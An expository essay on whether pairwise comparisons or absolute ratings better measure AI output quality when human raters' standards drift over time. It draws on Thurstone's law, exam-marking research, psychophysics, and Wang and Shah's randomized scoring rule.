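# Pairwise comparisons versus absolute ratings when raters' standards move

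## Ratings, comparisons and moving standards

People usually judge an AI system's output in one of two formats. A rating, also called an absolute or pointwise judgment, scores one output on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A comparison, also called a pairwise or relative judgment, picks the better of two outputs. Developers use both to find out whether a new model improves on the last one, and both can provide training data. Psychologists had both formats by the early 1930s, but AI complicates the choice between them because the outputs keep getting better and the people who judge them may become harder to please over time. If they do, a 4 given in June reflects a higher standard than a 4 given in January. Many researchers hold that comparisons avoid this problem.

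Suppose a rater scores a chatbot's answers out of 5. In January, the chatbot explains how to appeal a parking fine. The answer is serviceable but leaves out the deadline, and the rater gives it a 4. By June, the developer has a better version, whose answer to the same question includes the deadline and a draft letter. The rater gives that answer a 4 too, so the ratings show no improvement. If the rater then sees the January answer again, unlabelled among the June answers, and gives it a 3, the rater must be using the scale differently, because the answer is the same.

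In the comparison format, the rater sees two answers and picks one. If the developer pairs the January answer with the June answer, the June answer wins, and the data shows the improvement. But if the developer only pairs answers from the current version with each other, the January and June files are separate lists of picks, and neither shows that the June answers were better. Even a pick between a January and a June answer doesn't record their level, meaning how good they are in themselves, since an answer can beat another without being any good. Lambert warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in such data is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

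### Why developers collect these judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. The model makes too many attempts during training for people to judge each one, so developers collect a smaller set of human judgments and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an output is. These predictions then guide the training of the first model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed this method on simulated robots and Atari games, and they asked people which of two short video clips they preferred instead of asking for a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that follows written instructions.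 Their raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. For evaluation, raters also scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. According to Lambert, developers still usually train on comparisons or rankings and often keep ratings as supplementary data.

Training might also change raters' standards. Ouyang and colleagues describe a process in which a developer can repeatedly collect judgments on the current best model's answers, fit a new reward model, and train a better model. Raters who stay with such a project see better and better answers. If a score of 4 given in June requires a better answer than a 4 given earlier, and the developer pools all the scores, the reward model learns from two different scales with the same labels.

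### Three ways for a standard to move

A rating involves two steps. The rater forms an impression of how good an answer is, then turns that impression into a score. Latent quality is the answer's position on the rater's internal scale of better and worse. Nobody observes it, so researchers infer it from the judgments. A threshold is the point on that scale above which the rater gives a certain score, such as "good". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, similarly separate a verdict into the vote, the quality the voter perceives, and the voter's threshold for accepting an answer. Latent quality reflects the rater's view, which can be mistaken. A rater who never checks dates can place an answer with a false date very high on the scale.

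In an invented example, the January answer about the parking fine sits at 60 on an internal scale from 0 to 100, and the June answer sits at 85. In January the rater gives a 4 to anything above 55 and a 5 to anything above 80, so the June answer would have earned a 5 then. By June every threshold has risen by 15 points, so an answer must be above 55 for a 3, above 70 for a 4 and above 95 for a 5. The June answer gets a 4, and the January answer, still at 60, would now get a 3.

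This is recalibration, in which the thresholds move while the rater's ordering of outputs stays the same. The thresholds need not all move by the same amount. Suppose only the threshold for a 5 rises, from 80 to 95, because the rater has seen a few superb answers and now saves the top score for them. Both answers about the parking fine then get a 4, although the rater finds one of them plainly better. The scale has stretched in this case, whereas before it had shifted. Someone repairing the scores afterwards can undo the shift in this example by adding one point to every June score, but that doesn't separate two answers that the stretch has left with the same score.

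Reweighting is a change in how much the rater cares about each property of an output, and it can change how the rater ranks outputs. For example, in January a rater might prefer a polished answer with a wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date. By June, when nearly every answer is polished, the rater looks at the dates first and picks the clumsy one. The answers have moved on the rater's internal scale, which reverses the comparison and may also lower the polished answer's rating and raise the clumsy one's.

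Reweighting can also come from changes in the raters' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could correctly prefer one answer in the first phase and a different one in the second, without having become stricter.

Closer scrutiny is harder to classify as recalibration or reweighting, but it is probably reweighting. Chen and colleagues list it with a higher threshold as a way for a voter to become pickier, and they point out that one can't distinguish the two from a vote alone. A rater who starts checking facts has in effect given accuracy more weight, so answers with errors fare worse. Scrutiny would look like recalibration to an observer only if the extra flaws were spread evenly over all the answers.

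A context effect is a change in an answer's score that depends on what else is in the batch and would reverse if the original batch returned. For example, an answer might get a 4 among weak answers on Monday, a 3 among strong ones on Tuesday, and a 4 again when the weak batch comes back on Wednesday. In 1965, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a theory of category ratings in which the label a thing receives depends on where it falls among the things the judge has encountered.

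Context effects and recalibration differ partly in timescale. In psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, a judge's reference point pools all the judge's past experience of the kind of thing being judged. On that account, recalibration is itself a sort of context effect, in which the batch spans months and nobody can replace it. In practice, a developer can deal with an ordinary context effect by shuffling old and new answers into the same batch, so that raters judge them all against the same alternatives, but shuffling will not restore the January thresholds of a rater who has recalibrated.

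Health researchers draw similar distinctions, because they ask patients to score their own pain or quality of life before and after an illness. They call the problem response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, defined it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation that results from a change in internal standards, in values, or in the person's idea of what quality of life is. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, illustrate the change in standards with a person who scores a chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers a renal colic, and afterwards scores the same back pain at 3 because the worst pain they can imagine is now worse. Their example of changed values is someone who cares more about relationships and less about physical functioning after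 a crippling car crash. The health literature calls that reprioritization, and it is what reweighting means here. A changed idea of what is being rated, such as coming to count exhaustion as part of mental health, can be treated as an extreme case of reweighting, in which a property that used to count for nothing now counts for something.

The match is imperfect. Vanier and colleagues treat question order and anchoring on earlier information as rival explanations that a researcher must rule out before claiming response shift, and context effects belong roughly in that group. They also took recalibration and the other changes out of the definition. They define response shift as the difference between the change in a patient's scores and the change in what the scores should measure, with recalibration as one possible cause. Researchers who study AI output have an easier task in one respect.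 While a patient cannot experience last January's back pain again to rescore it, a developer can store a chatbot's answer unchanged as a reference output and have raters judge it again later.

### The claim and the disagreement around it

The claim for comparisons is that when a rater recalibrates, their ratings of unchanged outputs can change while their choices between those outputs stay the same. To choose between the two answers about the parking fine, the rater needs only the answers' positions, 60 and 85, and doesn't use the thresholds. Because raters make mistakes and contradict themselves, the standard statistical models of comparison, the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, use the probability that one output is chosen over another. The claim then becomes that recalibration does not change this probability.

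Stated this way, the claim is nearly true by definition, because recalibration means a change that leaves the ordering the same. Whether real raters' standards change in this way is an open question. If much of the change is reweighting, comparisons shift too, which is consistent with the claim.

It also covers only pure comparisons, which are less common than they seem. Chatbot Arena, the public site whose votes Chen and colleagues analyse, shows two answers side by side but also offers a button for "both are bad", and a voter who presses it has applied a threshold. Graded comparisons have a milder form of the same problem. Lambert describes a five-step scale that runs from A being much better, through a tie, to B being much better. A rater needs no threshold to decide which answer is better, but does need one to decide how big a lead counts as "much" or how small a lead counts as a tie,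 and that threshold could drift.

One response to these problems is to collect comparisons instead of ratings. *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of AI tools that build apps and websites, collects only choices between designs, on the grounds that designers interpret a scale differently and so disagree about scores. *GenArena* (2026), which covers image generation, uses comparisons to reduce what it calls "calibration drift" in scores, although its judges are AI models, not people. The two problems are separate, since two designers can use a scale differently even if neither changes over time. Comparisons address both because choosing between two items doesn't involve anyone's thresholds for scores.

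Defenders of ratings argue that some decisions depend on absolute quality. Someone deciding whether to release a medical chatbot needs to know if its answers are good enough, and wins over last year's chatbot do not show that. These defenders treat a shift in raters' standards as ordinary measurement error, which can be estimated and subtracted. Chen and colleagues themselves caution against removing the whole shift, because some of it may reflect real growth in users' needs, and those users should register as less satisfied.

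A third view favors using both formats, and the title of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) sums it up fairly well. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) observe that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, whereas a comparison is unambiguous but carries only relative information. To pick the best few items from a large pool, they propose relying more on ratings early, to separate the good from the bad, and more on comparisons later, to rank the good ones.

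Most of the disagreement among the three views can be tested. If ratings of unchanged outputs hardly fall as models improve, there is much less reason to worry about moving standards. If they do fall, it matters whether a developer can measure the drift and correct for it, because corrected ratings would still carry information about absolute quality. Comparisons also need to be tested for stability over months in which raters may come to value different things. Losing information about absolute quality matters for a release decision but not for a leaderboard. Which format trains better models is a separate question that these tests may not settle. A developer who collects every rating within two weeks has little drift to worry about, and even perfectly stable comparisons may give the reward model too little information.

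## The case for comparisons

The mathematical argument for comparisons goes back to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago who published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People can say which of two samples is better, but they don't always give the same answer about the same pair. Thurstone worked out how to use that inconsistency to build a scale.

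### Thurstone's law

Thurstone supposed that the strength of a specimen's impression on a judge varies from one look to the next. For specimen A, the strength follows a normal distribution with mean m_A and standard deviation s_A. For specimen B, it follows a normal distribution with mean m_B and standard deviation s_B. Each mean is the specimen's latent quality. In each comparison, the judge picks the specimen that makes the stronger impression on that occasion.

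So A wins whenever A's impression minus B's is greater than zero. This difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is m_A − m_B, and its variance is s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B, where r is the correlation between the two impressions. Dividing the mean by the square root of the variance gives A's lead in units of noise, and the bell curve converts that lead into a probability:

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B))

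Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Two equally good specimens each win half the time, but if one is better, it wins more often as the gap in quality grows relative to the noise.

The correlation r covers anything that moves both impressions at once. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting and children's drawings, and he set r to zero in the simpler versions of the law.

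The simplest version, Case V, also assumes that every specimen has the same spread s. The correlation r only has to be the same for every pair, not zero, because the bottom of the fraction is then always s√(2(1 − r)) and can be used as the unit of measurement. If r is zero, a specimen that wins 75% of its comparisons against another is about 0.95 spreads better. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but he seems to have used it more than any other case, according to *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), a review of how British examination boards use comparisons. Thurstone doubted that spreads were equal for English compositions or oriental rugs, and they are probably no more equal for long chatbot answers.

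The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with the logistic function, which has almost the same shape and is easier to compute. If A and B have scores b_A and b_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_A − b_B))

The log-odds that A wins are then b_A − b_B. Christiano and colleagues used this form to train their reward model. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, consider the choice between the two models a matter of preference.

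Both statistical models need judges to disagree some of the time. If A wins all 30 comparisons against B, the best-fitting distance between them is infinite, and the data can't show whether A is slightly better or much better. Comparisons are more informative when the two items are closely matched. Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, calculates that a comparison with 80–20 odds carries 64% as much information as an even one, and one with 90–10 odds carries 36%. Comparisons therefore suit a developer whose successive models improve in small steps.

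### What happens when the threshold moves

If a rater calls an output "good" whenever its impression exceeds a threshold t, then

P(output rated good) = Φ((m − t) / s)

A five-point scale has four thresholds, and the same formula gives the chance of passing each one. The main argument for comparisons is that this formula includes a threshold and Thurstone's does not. This matters because thresholds can shift. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that a rating scale can vary substantially between people, even after careful training, and from one day to another for the same person.

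Suppose a rater's impressions of answers from a developer's January model average 0.5 on the rater's internal scale, and impressions of the June model's answers average 1.0. The impressions are independent, and their spread is 1 for each model, which includes both real differences between answers and the rater's own inconsistency. In January the rater's threshold for "good" is 0.5, so the rater calls Φ(0), or 50%, of the January answers good. By June the threshold has risen to 1.0, so the rater also calls 50% of the June answers good, and the ratings show no progress.

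If the rater sees one answer from each model and picks the better one, the June model wins with probability Φ(0.5/√2), or about 64%. It doesn't matter whether the rater makes these comparisons with January's threshold or June's:

| Threshold for "good" | January answers rated good | June answers rated good | Comparisons that June wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 50% | 64% |
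| 1.5 | 16% | 31% | 64% |

If the threshold had stayed at 0.5, the ratings would have risen from 50% to 69%, and the developer would not have needed comparisons. If it had risen to 1.5 by June, the ratings would have fallen from 50% to 31% even though the model improved. The win rate is 64% whatever the threshold. This lead is modest, since the January model still wins more than a third of the time, but a hundred independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish it from an even split.

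### Severe and lenient examiners

School examinations have a version of this problem in which the standard varies between people instead of over time. A large examination may need several hundred markers, some stricter than others. British boards also have to check that a grade from one board is worth the same as a grade from another. They used to ask examiners whether another board's scripts met the standard they had in mind. In the 1990s the boards began to ask which of two scripts was better. *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system* (Pollitt and Elliott, 2003) describes this change as a switch from internal standards to direct comparison.

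Pollitt proposed replacing marks with comparisons altogether. He argued that a judge brings the same personal standard to both scripts, so the standard cancels out, much as the better of two teams will probably win at any level of competition. In *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, Bramley and Oates (2010) give the example of a severe judge who thinks two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient judge who thinks they both deserve an A. They can still agree on which piece is better.

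Bramley sets out the algebra, following a 1978 paper by the psychometrician David Andrich. Let F be a judge's severity, meaning how much lower every script registers with this judge than with the average judge. Script A then makes an impression of m_A − F plus a random error, and script B makes one of m_B − F plus another random error. The judge's choice depends on the difference between these impressions, which is m_A − m_B plus the difference between the errors, so F cancels. F stays in the rating formula, where the chance of a "good" becomes Φ((m − F − t)/s), and an extra half point of severity lowers that chance exactly as much as an extra half point on the threshold.

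Bramley acknowledges that a statistician can also remove severity from ratings by estimating how strict each judge is, but comparisons have the advantage of not needing that estimate.

*Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) tested the method on 564 geography essays about river flooding. Twenty-three teachers and examiners picked the better essay of each pair without a mark scheme. The rank order had a reliability of 0.97, so about 3% of the variation in the essays' estimated scores came from measurement error.

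That impressive figure is partly due to the number of readings. Each essay took part in about 12 comparisons, whereas an ordinary script gets one or two markers. The software also chose pairs of similar quality as it went along, and *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites research suggesting that this inflates the reliability figure. The trial shows that judges with different standards can produce a consistent ranking, but because the judging lasted 15 days, it couldn't show whether one judge's choices would stay the same over several months.

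### How general the result is, and what it requires

The result holds under any strictly increasing transformation of the rater's internal scale, meaning a change that moves positions without swapping or merging any two of them. It doesn't require bell curves, or every threshold to move by the same amount. If A made the stronger impression before the change, it still does afterwards, and the rater makes the same choice. The doubts about Case V therefore apply to the distances a researcher calculates from win rates, not to the claim that a rater's choices stay the same after recalibration.

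Win rates can still move for other reasons. If the rater in the example became less consistent, so that the spread doubled to 2 and the means stayed the same, the June model's win rate would fall from 64% to 57%. A developer who treated the win rate as a measure of progress would wrongly conclude that the June model's lead had shrunk.

The standard cancels only if the same rater judges both outputs together, by one standard. If the rater applies severity F₁ to the January answer and F₂ to the June answer, the June answer's average lead changes from 0.5 to 0.5 − (F₂ − F₁). With half a point more severity on the June answer, the lead disappears and the win rate falls to 50%. A similar problem arises when one rater judges the old answer and another judges the new one. It also arises when a developer subtracts January's average rating from June's, because each model was rated against a different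 standard, even though the calculation looks like a comparison.

Unequal severity can also affect a genuine comparison. A rater who knows which answer came from the new model may expect more of it. The examination boards had a similar worry about judges' loyalty to their own boards, and Bramley reports that they usually kept judges from assessing their own board's scripts. A developer can hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers.

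It is harder to make sure that raters judge long outputs together. Thurstone's judges could take in two handwriting samples almost at a glance, but an examiner has to read one script and then the other. As Kelly and colleagues relate, Bramley warned that such judges might fall back on an internal standard, which comparisons are supposed to make unnecessary. This may not matter much if the standard drifts slowly. A standard that takes months to rise will be practically the same for two scripts read within five minutes, so it still cancels in the comparison. It would matter if reading the first script changed the standard applied to the second.

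Allowing ties would bring back a threshold, because judges would have to decide how close two scripts must be to count as equal. None of the studies in Bramley's review allowed ties, and some judges were told to toss a coin if they couldn't decide. Bramley adds that judges must share an idea of what makes a script better, since only differences in severity cancel. The argument for comparisons therefore doesn't cover judges who change how much weight they give to different qualities.

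These conditions apply within a single comparison, so different comparisons can come from raters with different standards. Suppose a lenient rater in March prefers the March model to the January model at odds of 2 to 1, and a stricter rater in June prefers the June model to the March model at the same odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the June model should beat the January model at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two directly. Bramley and Oates describe the same idea in examinations, where including some scripts from earlier years ties the new scale to the old one. But errors build up along such a chain, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk show in simulations that estimates become less certain the further an item is from the reference point. Some direct comparisons between the first and last models would help a developer measure a year's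 progress.

### Whether all judgment is relative

The objection to absolute ratings so far has been that raters' thresholds move. A more radical objection is that raters cannot judge an output on its own at all. Pollitt quotes the psychologist Donald Laming: "There is no absolute judgment. All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another." According to Pollitt, an examiner who marks an essay against a written description of a grade is really comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined, and each examiner has a different set in mind.

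If that is right, a rater who gives a chatbot's answer a 4 is comparing it with answers they have seen before. As the models improve, so do the remembered answers, and the rater's standards should rise no matter how careful they are. A pairwise comparison at least shows every rater the same alternative.

Much of the evidence comes from a simple laboratory task called absolute identification. For example, a participant hears tones that differ only in pitch and has to give the number assigned to each one. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviewed decades of such experiments and found that people are surprisingly bad at the task. For pitch, performance levels off at about 2.3 bits of information, which corresponds to identifying about five tones without error. Yet the same people can easily tell any two neighbouring tones apart.

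Poor hearing doesn't explain this, because performance hardly changed in one experiment when Brown, Neath and Chater spaced the tones further apart, widening their range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz. People tend to give a number too close to that of the previous tone, and they show a weaker bias away from the tones before that. Stewart and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people judge how far the new tone is from the last one, then work out its number from the last tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just told them. In the model, people store no lasting memory of how high each tone is.

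Guest, Adelman and Kent, in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested whether people can make the judgments that this model requires. They showed 16 students lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and asked how many sizes separated each line from the one before. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. When the same line appeared twice in a row, the students correctly answered zero only 35% of the time. The researchers then worked out which line each answer implied. These implied identifications were much less accurate than those of another group who had identified the lines directly. The researchers concluded that people probably compare each line with examples of all the lengths in long-term memory.

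Guest and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter. As they acknowledge, people might use differences between lines without being able to report them, and their participants received different feedback from participants in the usual task. The two sides have also moved closer together. In *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, Stewart and Matthews defend the relative model but accept that when items are unevenly spaced, people need some long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out. They deny only that this knowledge has to link each magnitude directly to a label.

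For chatbot ratings, the dispute matters mainly because the two theories differ on how stable ratings can be. If raters judged each answer only against the last one, their scores would depend heavily on the order of the answers. If they use long-term memories, their standards could be steadier, although those memories might also change as raters see better answers. Neither theory necessarily applies to chatbot answers, which vary in many respects, while tones and lines vary in only one. The algebra of severity and thresholds holds under both theories.

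Laming also supports comparisons less strongly than the famous quotation suggests. Kelly and colleagues point out that people who cite him in favor of comparisons usually leave out his remark that these judgments are "little better than ordinal". He thought people were better at comparing things than at judging them singly, but not good at either, and he warned that without an objective basis for comparison they are open to the slightest suggestion. He advised that examinations should contain only questions that markers can score objectively.

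## The case for ratings

A ranking of chatbot answers doesn't show how far apart the answers are, whether any of them is good, or how they compare with answers outside the ranking. Scores can carry this information, but defenders of ratings have to explain how they still do so when raters use the scale differently. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favor comparisons, and the only exception they know of is Wang and Shah (2018), *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Wang and Shah prove that scores can be useful even when two reviewers have no standard in common.

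### What a score adds

A score can record how good an answer is on its own, which a comparison can't. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models can't distinguish one set of answers from another in which every answer is better by the same amount. Fageot and colleagues list threshold decisions as a use for ratings.

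Scores can also rank a January answer against a June answer without a chain of comparisons linking them, if the scale means the same thing in both months. Even when a chain exists, the error depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues prove that the error grows faster with the number of versions when a developer compares each version of a model only with the next one than when the developer compares them all with a single fixed version.

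Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for recording how much better one answer is than another. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two comparisons out of three, although most people would rather have A. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can find the preferred model in every such case. Win rates don't help when one answer almost always wins, because it would do so whether the other had a spelling mistake or a dangerous error. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

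Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. This took the raters roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. The study is a better argument for measuring the gap between two answers than for scoring each one from 1 to 5, because each amount still describes a difference between a pair. Whitfill and Slocum also reject ordinary five-point scales for this purpose, since a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1.

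### Two reviewers with no common standard

Wang and Shah imagine two papers submitted to a conference and two reviewers who each score one, assigned by coin flip. Each reviewer converts a paper's true quality into a score in their own way, as long as they would give a better paper a higher score. One might be lenient and the other strict, or one might give every paper nearly the same score. An adversary may even choose the reviewers' scoring habits to be as misleading as possible.

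Researchers often respond to such differences by discarding the scores and keeping each reviewer's ranking. Here each reviewer has read only one paper, so there is no ranking to keep, and anyone who relies on rankings has to guess.

Choosing the paper with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose the true qualities lie between 0 and 1, one reviewer reports them correctly, and the other adds 1 to everything. The generous reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, but because a coin flip decides who reviews which paper, it is the better paper only half the time. Any other fixed rule must sometimes choose the lower-scored paper. Two reviewers who agree completely could give scores that trigger that choice, and the rule would then be wrong at least half the time. Wang and Shah conclude that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always makes the same choice given the same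 information, is guaranteed to beat guessing.

They get around this by adding chance. Their rule picks the higher-scored paper with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where the gap is the difference between the two scores, and w is an increasing function whose values start at 0 or above and stay below 1. One option is w(x) = x/(1 + x). If the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, the gap is 0.4, w is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and the rule picks the paper with 0.8 about 64% of the time.

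That 64% is the chance of picking the higher-scored paper. The chance of picking the better paper also depends on the scores the reviewers would have given if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose paper A is better than paper B, and the lenient reviewer would give A 0.8 and B 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give A 0.5 and B 0.4.

| Assignment | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of picking A |
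|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer reads A, strict reviewer reads B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 64% |
| Strict reviewer reads A, lenient reviewer reads B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 42% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 53% of the time. Always taking the higher score would be right only when the lenient reviewer reads A, which happens 50% of the time.

The advantage comes from the size of the gap between the two scores. If the lenient reviewer has the better paper, leniency and quality both widen the gap. If the lenient reviewer has the worse paper, leniency and quality partly cancel and the gap is narrower, so the rule is less likely to pick the higher score when that score is misleading.

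The same reasoning works for any two reviewers. Let f₁ and f₂ be the ways they turn quality into scores. Both would score A above B, so f₁(A) + f₂(A) is greater than f₁(B) + f₂(B). Rearranging gives

f₁(A) − f₂(B) > f₁(B) − f₂(A)

The left side is A's lead under one assignment, and the right side is B's lead under the other. Because A's lead is larger and w is increasing, the rule is right more than half the time overall.

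However, the advantage can be tiny. If each reviewer saw a difference of only 0.001 between the papers, and the lenient reviewer still scored 0.4 higher than the strict one, the rule would be right about 50.03% of the time. No choice of w guarantees a minimum advantage. Wang and Shah show that their problem reduces to a game described by Thomas Cover, in which one player writes different numbers on two cards and the other turns over a random card and guesses whether its number is the larger. Gnedin (2016) explains in *Guess the Larger Number* that the guesser can always be right more than half the time by drawing a random number and guessing that the visible number is the larger only if it exceeds the draw. If the drawn number falls between the two on the cards, the guess must be right. But the first player can choose numbers that make this advantage as small as they like.

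With more reviewers, a small advantage can add up. Wang and Shah consider a test in which a random half of the reviewers score one item and the rest score the other. They prove that comparing the two averages isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, however many reviewers take part, because one extremely biased reviewer can decide the result. Comparing medians isn't guaranteed to work either. A method that does work pairs reviewers from the two halves, applies the randomized rule to each pair, and takes a majority vote. If every pair were like the one in the table, a hundred pairs would identify the better item about 72% of the time, and a thousand pairs about 97%.

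The guarantee still holds if the scores contain independent random noise. It also extends to reviewers who score two items each and so provide some rankings. In that case, Wang and Shah's method recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only the rankings, assuming every true order was equally likely beforehand.

This protection against biased reviewers makes the rule less accurate with good ones. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, whereas taking the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, and taking the higher score was no better than guessing.

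### When the standard rises over time

The two reviewers in the theorem could be the same rater in January and, with stricter standards, in June. But the theorem needs the coin flip, and there isn't one here because nobody could have scored the June answer in January.

Suppose B is the January answer and A is the better June answer. The rater gives B 0.7 in January and A 0.5 in June, so only the bottom row of the table applies. The rule picks the June answer 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. More data makes this worse, since a majority vote over a thousand such pairs would almost always choose the January answer.

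A different rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the answer and the standard changed together, which confounds their effects. A stricter rater or a worse answer would explain a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 equally well.

A developer can restore random assignment by saving the January answers and mixing them into the June session. Each rater then scores either the old answer or the new one, chosen at random. Strict raters are no more likely than lenient raters to get the new answer, so the guarantee applies again. If each rater scores both answers, the developer can check which one scored higher, but a pairwise comparison would also show that.

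The developer should also shuffle the order within the session. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) warns that even experts' scores can depend on order, for example when the quality of the candidates changes and no longer matches what the experts expect. If raters saw all the old answers first, their standards might change before they reached the new ones, and the difference between the answers would again be confounded with the change in standards.

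### How noisy scores are

Wang and Shah assume that a reviewer's scores match the order in which that reviewer would rank the items. They consider this reasonable for careful work such as peer review, but not for quick online tasks. Shah, Parekh and colleagues had already studied such tasks in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). In theory, scores should contain at least as much information as comparisons, because sorting the scores gives a ranking. That argument assumes that people compare two things by scoring each one in their heads.

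Shah and colleagues compared the two methods in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. Some people gave numerical answers, and others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. The researchers then worked out which choices the numbers implied. When the questions were about distances between American cities, people who compared pairs were wrong 17% of the time, while the numerical estimates implied the wrong choice 46% of the time, barely better than chance. The gap was much smaller when people guessed ages from photographs, with error rates of 13% for comparisons and 17% for numerical estimates. Comparisons did better in all seven tasks, although two tasks had no correct answer, so the researchers measured disagreement instead.

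The comparison groups also finished faster, partly because pairing the questions left them fewer to answer. But Fageot and colleagues list speed as an advantage of ratings. Both could be right, since a rater can take in two photographs at a glance but needs time to read a second long answer.

Fewer errors per judgment don't settle the matter, because each comparison provides at most one bit of information and a score can provide more. Shah and colleagues therefore analyzed a model in which each score equals the item's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. Comparisons follow the Thurstone model, with noise σ_o. If people make n judgments spread evenly over d items, the expected squared error per item is

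dσ_c² / n

for scores. For comparisons it is dσ_o²/n multiplied by a factor that the researchers could only bound. Doubling the number of judgments therefore roughly halves the error in either format. Shah and colleagues conclude that the better format depends on the noise in each judgment, not on the number of items or judgments.

The theorem barely helps to find the point at which ratings become the better choice, because the upper bound on the unknown factor is at least 400,000 times the lower bound. Shah and colleagues sensibly advise developers to measure the noise in both formats with a small trial on items whose true values they know.

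The researchers also estimated the true values in three of their experiments, using five people's answers at a time. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For counting spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, which is effectively a tie because the results varied so much between samples. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three experiments. However, the test left out one advantage of scores, which is that they carry information about level. The researchers removed that information when they rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1.

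For a developer whose raters are becoming stricter, the biggest weakness of this analysis is its assumption that errors are independent. Independent errors average out as scores accumulate, but if every June score is 0.2 too low, the average of a million of them will also be 0.2 too low.

### Coarse scales and unknown thresholds

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study the limits of a coarse rating scale in a setting without noise. In their model, all users agree on the order of the items, but each gives a thumbs-up to anything above a personal threshold, which is unknown. A user's ratings can separate two items only if that user's threshold falls between them, so the platform needs both lenient and strict users. If everyone had the same threshold, the ratings could only divide the items into two groups.

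The number of users needed to rank n items almost perfectly grows in proportion to n². With 100 items, 10,000 users would leave about one pair of neighboring items in an unknown order, on average, if the thresholds are spread out in the same way as the items. A five-point scale has four thresholds instead of one, which cuts the number of users to about 2,500. A sorting algorithm could rank the 100 items perfectly with fewer than 700 error-free comparisons. Ratings are much more competitive when a rough ranking is enough. About n log n ratings can place each item within a roughly constant distance of its true rank, and the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking grows at the same rate.

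Villemaud and colleagues note that Wang and Shah's result relies on continuous scales. Wang and Shah say that it extends to discrete ones, but that the rule may then only match guessing. For example, if the lenient reviewer would give both papers a 4 and the strict reviewer would give both a 3, the gap is 1 under either assignment, so the rule does no better than guessing.

Ratings are also less efficient when the users' thresholds are distributed differently from the items. In Villemaud and colleagues' model, the number of users needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the average of (f_X/f_Y)² over the users' thresholds, where f_X is the density of items at a threshold and f_Y is the density of thresholds there. This average is 1 if items and thresholds have the same distribution. If the items all fall in the top tenth of the scale while the thresholds stay evenly spread, the average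 rises to about 10, because only a tenth of the users can tell any of the items apart.

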